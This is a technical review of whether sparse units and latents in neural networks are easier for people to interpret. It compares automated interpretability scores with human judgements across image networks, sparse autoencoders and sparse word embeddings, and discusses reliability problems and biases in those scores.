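- In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model decides whether they fit the description.

Suppose a unit's activations on six tokens are 0, 0, 4, 0, 2 and 0. If the model predicts 1 for both active tokens and 0 for the rest, the correlation is 0.93. If it predicts 1 for only the stronger token, the correlation is 0.88. A description can therefore miss half of the tokens that activate a unit and still have nearly as high a correlation, if it covers the strongest.

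A high score requires the unit to follow a pattern, the explainer to find it and the predictor to apply it. A low score could come from a failure in any of the three, so it doesn't prove that the unit is unclear to people. OpenAI also warns that a high-scoring description may fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, and that it doesn't cover how the unit affects the model's output. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops might lead the model to write a capital letter next or help it count sentences.

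Researchers can also raise the score without aiming for sparsity. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, the neurons in one layer had an average simulation score of 0.147. OpenAI then adjusted directions in that layer to correlate better with the simulator's predictions, and these directions averaged 0.718.

In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a detection score with human judgments. Three annotators each studied 30 latents, wrote their own descriptions and predicted whether each latent would be active in 15 new texts. Their predictions matched those of the language model GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time. The correlation between human and model scores averaged 0.74, with values of 0.63, 0.74 and 0.86 for the individual annotators.

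The match rate is higher than the correlation partly because most latents scored close to the maximum. An annotator and the model disagreed on about 12 of 450 predictions, but when scores are so close together, a few disagreements can change how the latents rank. With 30 latents, a correlation of 0.74 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.52 to 0.87. The latents came from two kinds of autoencoder at five levels of L0, or about three for each combination if divided evenly, which is far too few to tell whether the model agrees with people equally well at every level of sparsity.

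### Finding intruders without a description

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, argue that a latent can make intuitive sense to people without having a short description. They adapted word intrusion to 32-token passages. A judge sees four passages that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and tries to pick the odd one out, with a 20% chance of being right by guessing.

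Highlighting shows which tokens activate the latent. The intruder has a similar number of highlighted tokens, chosen at random, so that it doesn't stand out for lacking them. Paulo and Belrose also divided each latent's activations into deciles by strength. All four activating passages in a question came from the same decile, and the score averages over the deciles.

Paulo and Belrose served as the human judges themselves. Across 56 latents, their accuracy averaged 65% overall and 78% on the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. The rank correlation between their scores and those of the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 was 0.85. The model's scores were generally lower, so it probably wasn't relying on patterns too obscure for people to see.

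Each latent's human score came from only 10 to 20 questions. In a smaller check of 40 latents, with three to five questions per latent, the two human judges' scores correlated at 0.87. The model's scores correlated with the two judges' scores at 0.86 and 0.69.

A version that needs less compute, which measures whether a small text-embedding model places activating passages close together, had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human scores. It compares whole passages and gives little weight to the tokens that activate the latent.

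### The machine interpretability score

For image units, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the two-choice task. They replaced the participant with DreamSim, the image-similarity model that Karantzas and colleagues used on neurons' preferred photographs. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strong and weak reference images, and $q^+$ and $q^-$ the new strong and weak images. The average similarity of an image $q$ to a set $E$ is $s(q,E)$. For each new image, the score compares its similarity to the two sets:

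$$\Delta_{\pm}=s(q^{\pm},E^+)-s(q^{\pm},E^-)$$

It then converts the difference between the two results into a probability of choosing correctly:

$$p=\sigma\big(\alpha(\Delta_+-\Delta_-)\big)$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with 0 mapping to 0.5. The machine interpretability score is the average of $p$ over 20 questions.

Only α is fitted to human answers. The researchers set it using 5% of the units that people had judged and report a value of 0.16. The published formula can't be quite right. DreamSim similarities lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying by 0.16 could never give a probability above 0.65, yet some units score 0.99. Presumably the formula should divide by 0.16. For example, suppose the strong image has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, and the weak image has a similarity of 0.3 to the strong references and 0.4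 to the weak ones. Then $\Delta_+-\Delta_-$ is 0.4, and dividing by 0.16 gives a probability of 0.92.

The score correlated with human accuracy at 0.80 across individual units and 0.98 across network averages. The unit correlation is close to the maximum of about 0.82 that noise in the human answers allows. An older similarity model, LPIPS, also reached 0.98 for networks but only about 0.5 for units. A score can therefore rank networks well but poorly identify which of their units people understand.

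The researchers then made predictions about units that nobody had judged. They chose the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each of two networks, and 236 people took the two-choice test. People did better on the high-scoring units than on the low-scoring ones, and the correlation between score and human accuracy was 0.85. This is good evidence that the score works, although testing only the extremes makes a high correlation easier to get. The score also depends on visual similarity, so it could underrate a unit whose images share an idea but look different.

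| Automated score | Units compared | Human answers per unit | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, Jin and colleagues | 30 latents | 15 from each of 3 annotators | 0.74 |
| Passage intruders, Paulo and Belrose | 56 latents | 10–20 | 0.85 (ranks) |
| Machine interpretability score, Zimmermann and colleagues | 767 image units | about 30 | 0.80 |

The evidence is much stronger for image units than for autoencoder latents in language models, the focus of most recent work.

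### Unstable scores and rankings

Automated scores also depend on the scoring procedure. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) rescored the same latents after changing the text collection, the random draw of examples, the explainer model or the wording of the description. Together, these choices changed scores more than the type of autoencoder did.

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. A value of 1 means each latent always gets the same score, and values below 0.5 count as poor. When only the random draw changed, detection had a reliability of 0.18 in one language model and 0.07 in the other, and simulation's was slightly below zero in both. On most measures, the ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance.

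Noise in an interpretability score limits how strongly sparsity, or anything else, can correlate with it. At a reliability of 0.18, even a perfect measure of a latent's true clarity would have an expected correlation of only about 0.42 (the square root of 0.18) with its detection score. Averaging ten independent draws would raise this limit to about 0.83. A weak correlation between sparsity and a single automated score is therefore poor evidence that sparsity doesn't predict interpretability.

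Average scores for a whole autoencoder are steadier. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for autoencoders. When Chanin rescored one autoencoder five times, its automated interpretability scores had a standard deviation of only 0.004. He calculates that two autoencoders need to differ by at least 0.016 for a comparison of single runs to be reliable. In Jin and colleagues' main comparison, their new autoencoder scored 0.924 and the standard version 0.921, which is too small a difference to mean much.

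A measure can be repeatable and still fail to rank similar autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants of one design, three times each, and scored them at several points during training. Only 7 of 34 measures clearly detected differences between the variants, and the automated interpretability score wasn't one of them. Most measures varied more between training runs and between points in training than between variants. Two other tests, which measure the effects of removing latents, were the only ones to fail the audit outright. Their scores could get worse as an autoencoder trained.

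### High scores without reading the description

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) asked how well a simple rule could do on fuzzing tests without seeing the description. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring autoencoder latents, stores the results of many such tests. In passages that activate a latent, its software marks only tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. In inactive passages, it marks random tokens, and their number matches how many tokens have any activation in an average active passage. As a result, inactive passages for GPT-2, a small language model, had 3.6 marks on average, while active ones had 1.9.

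A rule that was given the number of marks in the inactive passages, and that only counted marks, scored 0.969, where guessing scores 0.5. The language models that read the descriptions scored 0.838. On 500 new latents, a rule without that information still scored 0.902, against 0.844 for the language models. How much counting helps depends on how densely a latent fires within a passage. If it fires on only one token, both kinds of passage have one mark, so counting doesn't help.

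The language models may not have used this clue, since the score of the one Chen tested didn't change when Chen removed it. Chen doesn't claim that published rankings are wrong, but a score of 0.84 is hard to interpret when a rule that ignores the description does better. In a simulation test that Chen ran on ordinary stretches of text without such clues, scores averaged 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions shuffled between latents, so a carefully built test can measure whether a description fits.

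### One description, many latents

A description can be accurate and still fail to distinguish one feature from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 autoencoder features that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features from 18 places in two language models. On average, knowing a feature's label narrowed the choice to the equivalent of about seven features.

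McCann expects labels from language models to overlap even more, but this study can't establish that because people wrote all of its labels. Many of the features also come from the same area of grammar, so overlap may be less common in a whole dictionary. Sharing a label isn't always a fault, since two models can each have a clear feature for plural nouns. The problem is greater when one latent responds to plural nouns in algebra and another to plural nouns in science, because the shared label leaves out that difference.

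### How a test can favour rarely active units

Detection tests usually compare passages that activate a latent with random passages that don't, so an overly broad description lowers the score less for a rare latent than for a common one. Suppose one latent is active in 0.1% of passages and its description fits 1%, while another is active in 5% and its description fits 50%. Both descriptions cover every activating passage but are ten times too broad, so nine out of ten passages that fit either description don't activate the latent. However, the rare latent's description wrongly fits only 0.9% of inactive passages, compared with 47% for the common one. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on active and inactive passages, is therefore 0.995 for the rare latent and 0.76 for the common one, so the rare latent appears much clearer.

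Writing the description from only the strongest examples can add to this advantage. In a set of a million images, the top 200 are a fifth of the images that activate a unit active on 1,000, but only 0.04% of those that activate a unit active on 500,000, so the description can miss much more of the common unit's activity. If the common unit responds to outdoor scenes and its top images all show snowy mountains, an explainer may describe it as a unit for snowy mountains. That description will fail on most other images that activate the unit.

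The same problem can affect word intrusion. If a dimension is active for 80% of words, 60% of the words in its bottom half are active too, so an intruder may partly fit the theme. This can't happen with a dimension active for 5% of words. A sparse method could therefore score higher partly because its intruders are easier to spot.

Weaker activations are harder to understand. In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the most extreme new photographs with ones around the 99th percentile of a unit's activation, and human accuracy dropped sharply. The units that people had understood best were not necessarily easy to understand with the replacement photographs. In Paulo and Belrose's test, accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest activations than for the weakest.

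Testing every unit at a fixed percentile would create the opposite bias. A unit that is active on 1% of images is silent at its 95th percentile, so people would have nothing to recognise. Paulo and Belrose avoid this by sampling by decile within each unit's own activations. But if a heavier sparsity penalty removes a latent's weakest and least clear activations, the latent's average interpretability score across deciles will rise even though its strongest examples stay the same.

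Harder comparisons could reduce the advantage of rare latents. McCann proposes pairing a passage that activates one latent but not a similar one with a passage that does the reverse. A judge would have to use the description to tell the two latents apart, so a description that fitted both would score about 50%, however rare the latents were. This takes about 32 times as many model calls as an ordinary detection score, with eight similar latents and four pairs for each.

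## Within one network, are the sparser units the ones people understand?

A unit's sparsity can replace human testing only if it predicts whether people would understand the unit. The largest human test of this found a weak relation at best, and the evidence from autoencoders is mixed.

### The largest human test

Zimmermann and colleagues collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine image networks, and about 76,000 of them passed quality checks. They scored each unit by the share of trials in which people picked which of two photographs activated it more strongly. Average scores were around 80% for every network, but units within a network differed a lot. They suspected that rarely active units each respond to one particular image feature, which people might spot more easily.

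In most of these networks, a unit produces a map with one activation for each location in the image. The first measure of sparsity was the share of non-positive values in a unit's map, averaged over a standard set of test images. The second was the share of images on which the whole map was non-positive. Both are lifetime measures, but they can differ widely. If every test image were a portrait, a unit for eyes that was active at 2 of 196 locations in each one would score 99% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

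The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the human scores. A positive value means people did better on sparser units.

| Network | Silent share of the map | p | Share of images with a silent map | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | −0.13 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| DenseNet | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.34 | <0.01 |
| ResNet | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Robust ResNet | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
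| Clip ResNet | 0.31 | <0.01 | 0.40 | <0.01 |
| WideResNet | −0.13 | 0.23 | −0.10 | 0.36 |
| ViT | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Clip ViT | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| ConvNeXT | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.36 |

Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that there is no meaningful relation. The correlations are certainly small, but chance alone doesn't explain them well. Five of the 18 p-values are below 0.05, where chance would produce about one. With 84 units per network, the number the researchers aimed for, the 0.34 for DenseNet and the 0.40 for Clip ResNet would survive a correction for running 18 tests. On the second measure, eight of nine correlations are positive and the average is 0.18, with a standard error of about 0.05. The average on the first measure is 0.09, which could be chance. (The p-values for ResNet would fit a sample of roughly 240 better than one of 84, so that row may count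 some units more than once.)

A correlation of 0.18 is of little use for picking out the units people understand. If both quantities followed bell curves, the sparser of two units would be the one people understood better about 56% of the time. The machine interpretability score, which compares a unit's images with one another, had a correlation of 0.80 with the human answers. On the same assumption, choosing the unit with the higher score would be right about 80% of the time.

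### Could a stronger relation be hidden?

Noise in the human answers explains little of the low correlation. It limits the correlation to about 0.82, so correcting for it (0.18 divided by 0.82) gives only 0.22. The narrow range of scores isn't a good explanation either, since the machine interpretability score's correlation came close to the limit on the same units, with the same range.

A more serious problem is that the task is too easy, so a dense unit counts as clear if it is clear at the extremes of its activity, even if it is hard to interpret the rest of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues compared sparsity only with scores from this easy task, not from the harder versions, which used photographs that produced less extreme activity. Sparsity may therefore still predict how well people understand a unit's ordinary activity.

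A unit's depth in the network could also create a correlation or hide one. Suppose a unit has a 1% chance of being positive at each location, independently of the others. In a late layer with a 7-by-7 map, it would be silent on 61% of images, but in an early layer with a 56-by-56 map, it would almost never be silent. The second measure therefore depends partly on depth. Clip ResNet, which has the highest correlation, is also one of only two networks in which people clearly understood later layers better, so depth may explain much of its 0.40. DenseNet and Robust ResNet showed no such strong trend with depth, so depth is less likely to explain their correlations, but only a comparison of units within the same layer could rule it out.

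Both measures also treat zero as the line between active and silent, but many of the units came from layers whose activations can be negative, and the human test used the images with the most negative activations as its contrast. In the 15 GoogLeNet units examined, activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no gap between "on" and "off". Adding a constant to all of a unit's activations would change both sparsity measures but not the order of the images, so the human test would stay the same.

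Counting zeros also ignores how strong the activations are. For example, one unit might respond to 49 of 100 images at strength 1 and to one other image at strength 20, while another unit responds to 50 images at strength 1. Both output zero for half the images, but the Treves–Rolls index is 0.11 for the first and 0.50 for the second. If people find the first unit clearer because one kind of image stands out, neither measure in the table could detect the difference.

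The Gini index, the Hoyer measure and kurtosis would all separate these two units. No published study appears to have scored the same units both by one of these measures and by human judgement. Zimmermann and colleagues released their human answers, so researchers could easily fill this gap by running the networks again to collect activations. With 767 units, even a correlation of 0.1 would be distinguishable from chance. However, Gini and Hoyer require non-negative values, so researchers would first have to decide what counts as a unit's baseline. Subtracting the baseline halved the Treves–Rolls index for the macaque face cells described earlier.

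### Sparse "on the data manifold"

Klindt and colleagues seem to contradict the weak human result. They report that more interpretable units are more sparsely active across the "manifold" of natural images, the space in which similar images lie close together. Their interpretability index is the average similarity of the five images that activate a unit most, measured with LPIPS, a model of how alike two images look to people.

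For the sparsity analysis, the researchers took the same kind of top-five images, calculated the LPIPS distance between every pair, and placed the images on a flat map that keeps similar ones together. A unit counts as sparse if the images that activate it most are close together on the map. But closeness on the map reflects LPIPS similarity, which the interpretability index also measures. If the researchers had used the original distances for both measures, the correlation would have been perfect regardless of how the units behaved. The flat map distorts distances, which weakens the correlation, but the analysis still mostly compares a quantity with itself.

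This kind of sparsity also doesn't depend on how often a unit fires. A unit active on half of all images is sparse on the manifold if its top five images all show the same beach, while a unit active on only five images is not if those five have nothing in common. Lifetime measures would rate the second unit as sparser.

Klindt and colleagues also plotted activity across the map, and their features look much sparser than neurons in these plots. They obtained the features by K-means, which sorts activation vectors into a chosen number of groups and takes the centre of each. For the plots, they converted distance from a centre into an activation with an exponential function. They acknowledge that a different setting of that function would make the features look even sparser or the neurons more uniform.

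Another of their analyses comes closer to testing sparsity. Within one layer, they correlated each neuron's activity with the average activity of the others. Neurons whose activity rose and fell with that average had a lower interpretability index. This fits the idea that a neuron is easier to interpret when it fires alone, though a neuron can fire often without its activity tracking the average.

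They also compared K-means directions with the latents of a small autoencoder trained with an L1 penalty. Both scored higher than single neurons on the index, and K-means did best, averaging −0.0159 against −0.0188 for the best autoencoder. The units are arbitrary, and values nearer zero mean more similar images. K-means assigns each input to exactly one group, so its code is extremely sparse, with an L0 of 1. But it may have scored best because images near the centre of a group have similar activations by design, rather than because it is sparse. Images that strongly activate an autoencoder latent can differ in everything else the layer represents.

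The index has only modest support from human data. Klindt and colleagues used LPIPS to predict the choices of Zimmermann and colleagues' participants. It did best in the early layers of a ResNet, where it reached 0.71 (guessing scores 0.5), so Klindt and colleagues limited most of their analysis to an early layer.

They also applied the method to three sets of brain data: 449 recording sites in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, which helps recognise objects; 159 neurons in a macaque face area; and brain scans of eight people who each saw at least 9,000 photographs. In all three, K-means directions did better than single sites, neurons or scan locations on an automated version of the two-choice task. In the scans, the K-means directions also matched better between people and between sessions.

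These results suggest that single units may be the wrong axes to interpret in brains as well. Part of the advantage could come from averaging, since a direction that combines many noisy recordings is less noisy than any one of them. But Klindt and colleagues didn't compare how sparsely each neuron fired with how well it scored, so we can't tell from the brain data whether sparser neurons are easier to interpret.

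### What very dense latents encode

Most latents in an autoencoder are rarely active, and researchers have suspected that the few very active ones are harder to interpret. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced an autoencoder that learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. They report that latents active on more than 10% of tokens tend to be less interpretable, but that these make up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of about 131,000 latents, or fewer than 80. Even so, nearly 80 such latents would account for about eight or more of the latents active on an average token.

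Dense latents could be faults of the autoencoder's training, or they could reflect something dense in the network's activations. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). They removed the directions of the dense latents from the activations of a language model, Gemma 2 2B, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of rarer latents, the new autoencoder still learned dense ones. The density therefore comes from the language model, at least in the late layer they tested.

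Sun and colleagues then sorted dense latents by what they encode. Some track position, such as the distance from the last full stop or from the start of the text. The model needs this information at every token, so there is no reason for it to be sparse. Other latents, in early layers, respond to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs rather than function words.

Some latents near the model's output raise or lower the probability of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. One is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. Another is active on only 0.6% and raises the probability of tokens beginning with "br". The first is about 27 times as dense as the second and just as easy to describe. But the description concerns the next token, so a person who looks only at the text that activates the latent might well find no pattern.

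A dense latent's meaning can also change from one text to another. Some latents in the middle layers stay active over long stretches and seem to mark the current topic, whatever it is. Sun and colleagues boosted these latents while the model wrote, then had another language model judge which latent's examples the output resembled. The judgements were "unclear" 2–5% of the time when the examples came from the same text, and 53–80% of the time when they came from other texts. A person could understand such a latent within one document but fail to find a description that holds across documents.

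Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are just noisy mixtures of rarer features. In the autoencoder for layer 25, about 40% of the dense latents point partly along directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts next. Some of these help control how confident the model's predictions are, but the text that activates them doesn't reveal this role.

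Dense latents also tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, and one or the other may be active on most tokens. Someone who examines only one latent sees half of the quantity, like someone who looks only at the images that excite a V4 neuron and not at those that suppress it. The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that retraining an autoencoder from a different random start recovers the same overall space of dense directions but not the same individual latents, so the space may be meaningful even if no single latent is.

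Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports similarly mixed evidence for a transcoder, which resembles an autoencoder but predicts a layer's output instead of reconstructing its activations. The researchers found plausible interpretations for six of the ten densest features among 30 million. These included features for newlines, for places where a sentence is unlikely to end, and for commas, which are so common that a clean feature for them has to be dense.

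Penalising dense latents during training might therefore improve scores for the wrong reason. *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* proposes such a penalty, and a reader objects in a comment that it could split a truly dense direction into several rarer latents. Each latent might be easier to describe, but the set as a whole would reflect what the model represents less accurately.

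Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that, even when dense latents are included, the average score of randomly sampled latents hides frequent ones that nobody can interpret. They suggest weighting each latent by how often it fires. Suppose 990 latents are each active on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, and ten are each active on 30% and score 0.55. The plain average is 0.90, but the frequency-weighted average is 0.64, because about three of the four latents active on a typical token are dense. The weighted figure is closer to what someone would experience when trying to interpret the latents active on a sentence.

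### Are rare latents clearer or only easier to score?

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also found dense latents hard to interpret, in a model that predicts protein structure. The researchers first compared latents in a high-frequency band, where almost none were crisply interpretable. They then moved to 150 latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of frequency and used the intruder task, in which a judge picks the odd example out of five. They counted a latent as interpretable if accuracy was at least 50%. But they chose the lower band to study whether latents that reappear across training runs are clearer, so they were controlling for frequency rather than measuring its effect.

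For language models, part of any advantage for rare latents may come from how researchers cut the examples. Chen examined 17-token snippets stored on the Neuronpedia website, 91% of which have the latent's strongest activation on the middle token. A rule that predicts activity only on the middle token, without using any description, had an average correlation of 0.73 with the real activations of 500 latents.

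Chen's formula for this rule gives a correlation of 1 for a latent that is active only on the middle token, always at the same strength. The correlation drops to 0.34 if the latent is also active on eight of the other 16 tokens at 80% of that strength. A latent that fires on single tokens can therefore get a high simulation score without any help from its description, unlike one that fires over long stretches. Latents that fire over long stretches are often denser, but a sparse latent can also do so in a few rare texts.

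Chen had one model predict activations for 49 latents on both the stored snippets and ordinary stretches of text. Its predictions scored higher on the snippets for 44 of the latents. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73, so the order of the latents changed somewhat, but Chen's test didn't show that the position of the peak was responsible. The gap in scores varied with the length of the snippets.

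A link between rarity and automated scores wouldn't necessarily carry over to people. For the 56 latents that Paulo and Belrose judged themselves, their accuracy correlated at only 0.50 with a detection score and at 0.69 with a fuzzing score. They didn't compare either set of scores with how often the latents fire. With so few latents, a correlation between density and human accuracy would have to exceed about 0.26 to stand out from chance, which is more than Zimmermann and colleagues found in most of their networks.

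## Do people find word dimensions clearer when word vectors are made sparse?

Usually they do. In four studies that compared sparse and dense word vectors, people found the intruder (the word that doesn't belong) more often with the sparse ones. The gain ranged from 5 to 49 percentage points, but in every study something else changed along with sparsity.

### Why the raw dimensions seldom mean anything

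A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300, that represents a word. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe learn these lists from large collections of text, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. In the activation matrix, each word is a row and each dimension is a column.

Word2vec's training depends on the vectors only through their dot products, which measure how far two vectors point the same way. Rotating all the axes together leaves every dot product unchanged, so nothing in training favors axes that line up with topics. In GloVe, the top words on one of the dimensions where *mathematics* has its largest values are *robes*, *tito*, *aviation*, *backward* and *dioceses*.

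In *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017) compared 300 GloVe dimensions with 110 word categories, such as sciences, tools and animals. A few dimensions matched one category, but most categories were spread over many dimensions. When they scored each dimension by how well the words with its highest or lowest values matched its best category, GloVe scored little better than random numbers.

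### The human tests

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012), in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, factorised a table of how often words occur together, with an L1 penalty and no negative values. According to the 2025 review by Klindt and colleagues, people found the intruder 92.33% of the time with the sparse vectors, compared with 46.33% for a standard dense factorisation with 300 dimensions. Guessing among six words would be right 17% of the time. Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot (2024), in *From Communities to Interpretable Network and Word Embedding*, describe the sparse vectors as having 1,000 dimensions, so they may also have had more than three times as many dimensions as the dense ones.

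Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, started from finished dense vectors and rewrote each one as a longer code, using a reconstruction error and an L1 penalty much like those of a sparse autoencoder. They did this for four sets of vectors and tested 25 dimensions from each, so three judges answered 100 questions about dense dimensions and 100 about sparse ones. Average accuracy rose from 57% to 71%. Agreement between judges rose from 70% to 77%, and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, rose from 0.40 to 0.45. (The paper's text describes the rise from 57% to 71% as one in agreement, but its table shows that this is accuracy.)

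The study used the 25 dimensions with the highest variance, which may have favoured the sparse vectors. For GloVe, 25 dimensions are the top 8% of 300 dense dimensions but the top 0.8% of 3,000 sparse ones.

Subramanian and colleagues trained an autoencoder, SPINE, whose activations lie between 0 and 1. Its loss adds two sparsity terms to the reconstruction error, each with a weight of 1. If $z_{wh}$ is the activation of dimension $h$ for word $w$, and $\rho_h$ is the average of that dimension over all $V$ words, the terms are

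$$\text{ASL}=\sum_h \max(0,\ \rho_h-0.15)^2, \qquad \text{PSL}=\frac1V\sum_w\sum_h z_{wh}(1-z_{wh})$$

The first term, average sparsity loss, is a lifetime constraint because it penalises any dimension whose average activation over the vocabulary exceeds 0.15. In the four-by-four matrices described earlier, this loss is 0.72 for the single-unit matrix and 0.04 for each of the other two, whereas L1 is the same for all three. A dimension at 0.15 for every word incurs no average sparsity loss, but the second term, partial sparsity loss, penalises it by 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13, per word. The second term is zero for a dimension that is fully on for 15% of words and off for the rest. Together, the terms favour dimensions that are either on or off for each word and on for at most 15% of words, but neither prevents dead dimensions.

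Crowd workers judged 300 of SPINE's 1,000 dimensions. They found the intruder for 68.35% of them when the autoencoder started from GloVe and 74.83% when it started from word2vec. For the original dense vectors, they found it 22.97% and 26.08% of the time; guessing would give 20%. All three workers agreed on nearly half of the SPINE questions, about twice as often as for the dense vectors.

In *Word Equations* (Templeton, 2020), each dimension is named in advance. Templeton selected 3,000 words and wrote every other word as a weighted sum of a few of them, so *carbon* is 0.79 × *nitrogen* plus 0.3 × *fossil* plus other terms. Eleven more dimensions cover mostly grammatical properties, such as being a plural noun. These eleven are active on almost every word but have clear meanings by design. The average word has 20 active dimensions. *Carbon* also has 20, made up of nine of the selected words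 and all eleven of the added dimensions.

People found the intruder 31% of the time for the dense vectors, 77% for Faruqui and colleagues' method and 80% for Templeton's. The last two scores are too close to separate because their 95% confidence intervals overlap. Showing people the dimension's name raised Templeton's score to 84%.

Prouteau and colleagues compared SPINE with their own method, SINr, which has no sparsity penalty. SINr links words that occur together, divides the resulting network into communities of closely linked words, and makes each community a dimension. A word's value on a dimension reflects how many of its links go to that dimension's community, so most values are zero if most words link to few communities.

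SINr and SPINE were both trained on French news, and 19 master's students judged 200 dimensions of each. Each question contained a dimension's top three words and an intruder. The students found the intruder outright in 36% of SPINE questions and 35% of SINr questions. Including cases where they hesitated between the intruder and one other word, the figures were 56% and 60%. SINr showed no clear gain over SPINE despite having 4,708 dimensions to SPINE's 1,000.

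| Human test | Dense vectors | Faruqui and colleagues' method | Other sparse methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 46% | – | 92% |
| Faruqui and colleagues | 57% | 71% | – |
| Subramanian and colleagues, GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% (SPINE) |
| Subramanian and colleagues, word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% (SPINE) |
| Templeton | 31% | 77% | 80% |
| Prouteau and colleagues | – | – | 36% (SPINE), 35% (SINr) |

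The same sparse method scored from 28% to 77%, and SPINE's score fell by about half when the language, vocabulary and answer options changed, so only comparisons within a single study are informative. For example, Templeton's test may have been easier than Subramanian and colleagues'. Templeton drew the intruder from the bottom half of a dimension without also requiring it to rank high on another dimension, so some intruders may have stood out for reasons unrelated to the dimension being tested.

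### What changed along with sparsity

None of these papers reports human scores for one method at several levels of sparsity with all else fixed. They also report sparsity in different ways. Faruqui and colleagues give the share of zeros, which is 91% to 98%. Templeton gives the average number of active dimensions, or L0. Subramanian and colleagues give the target of 0.15 and some relative changes, but no final level. Prouteau and colleagues report no sparsity figure with their human test.

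The choice of measure affects how we interpret Faruqui and colleagues' result. Their sparse GloVe vectors have 3,000 dimensions and are 91% zeros, which leaves about 270 active dimensions per word (L0), compared with 300 in the dense vectors. For another of their four sets, L0 rose from 48 to about 67. Density, the more relevant measure when people judge single dimensions, fell from 100% to under 10% in both sets. Fewer active dimensions per word therefore wouldn't explain the result for these two sets.

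Templeton's results also give little reason to think that a lower L0 helps once vectors are sparse. Elsewhere in the paper, the comparison version of Faruqui and colleagues' vectors has 136 active dimensions per word. If Templeton used the same version in the human test, L0 differed by a factor of seven between two methods that people found about equally clear. The sparser vectors also did worse on analogy questions such as "man is to king as woman is to what?" Accuracy was 20% with 20 active dimensions, 50% with 127, and 88% for the dense originals.

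The number of dimensions may also be a cause. Subramanian and colleagues found that SPINE's dimensions became less interpretable when there were 500 of them and more interpretable when there were 2,000 or more, though the larger versions did much worse on other language tasks. In the extreme case where each word had its own dimension, the dimensions would be perfectly clear but wouldn't capture how words are related.

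SPINE's designers chose its settings using an automated measure of how well a dimension's top words fit together, while keeping reconstruction error below a limit. They ran Faruqui and colleagues' method with its recommended settings, which had been chosen for performance on word similarity. SPINE's lead of 33 to 40 points over that method may therefore come partly from being tuned on a measure close to the human test.

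The only direct comparison of sparsity penalties also used this automated measure. When Subramanian and colleagues replaced SPINE's two sparsity terms with an L1 penalty, coherence was lower at the same reconstruction error. When they removed the partial sparsity loss, the vectors were less sparse at similar error. They didn't report human judgements of either variant.

The text statistics used to build the vectors also matter. In Subramanian and colleagues' test, Faruqui and colleagues' method scored 14 points higher starting from word2vec than from GloVe. This difference is as large as the gain from sparsity in Faruqui and colleagues' own test.

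Murphy and colleagues' method and SPINE both exclude negative values, which could make dimensions clearer to people even if sparsity didn't. A dimension with positive and negative values has two ends, and the intrusion test uses only the top one. If the words at the bottom share a theme and those at the top don't, the dimension fails. A non-negative code would have to represent the two ends separately, so the end with the shared theme could pass.

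However, non-negativity can't be the whole explanation, because Templeton's vectors and those in Faruqui and colleagues' human test could have negative values, and both did better than dense vectors. Sparsity and non-negativity together don't guarantee clear dimensions either. Subramanian and colleagues describe Faruqui and colleagues' method in its non-negative form, yet it scored only 28% when applied to GloVe vectors.

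### Rotation as a control

Rotating word vectors changes the axes without changing the information or the number of dimensions. Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, used rotation methods that psychologists had developed for questionnaires. Let $\lambda_{ij}$ be the value of word $i$ on dimension $j$. The methods look for the rotation that minimises

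$$(1-\kappa)\sum_i\sum_{j\neq l}\lambda_{ij}^2\lambda_{il}^2+\kappa\sum_j\sum_{i\neq l}\lambda_{ij}^2\lambda_{lj}^2$$

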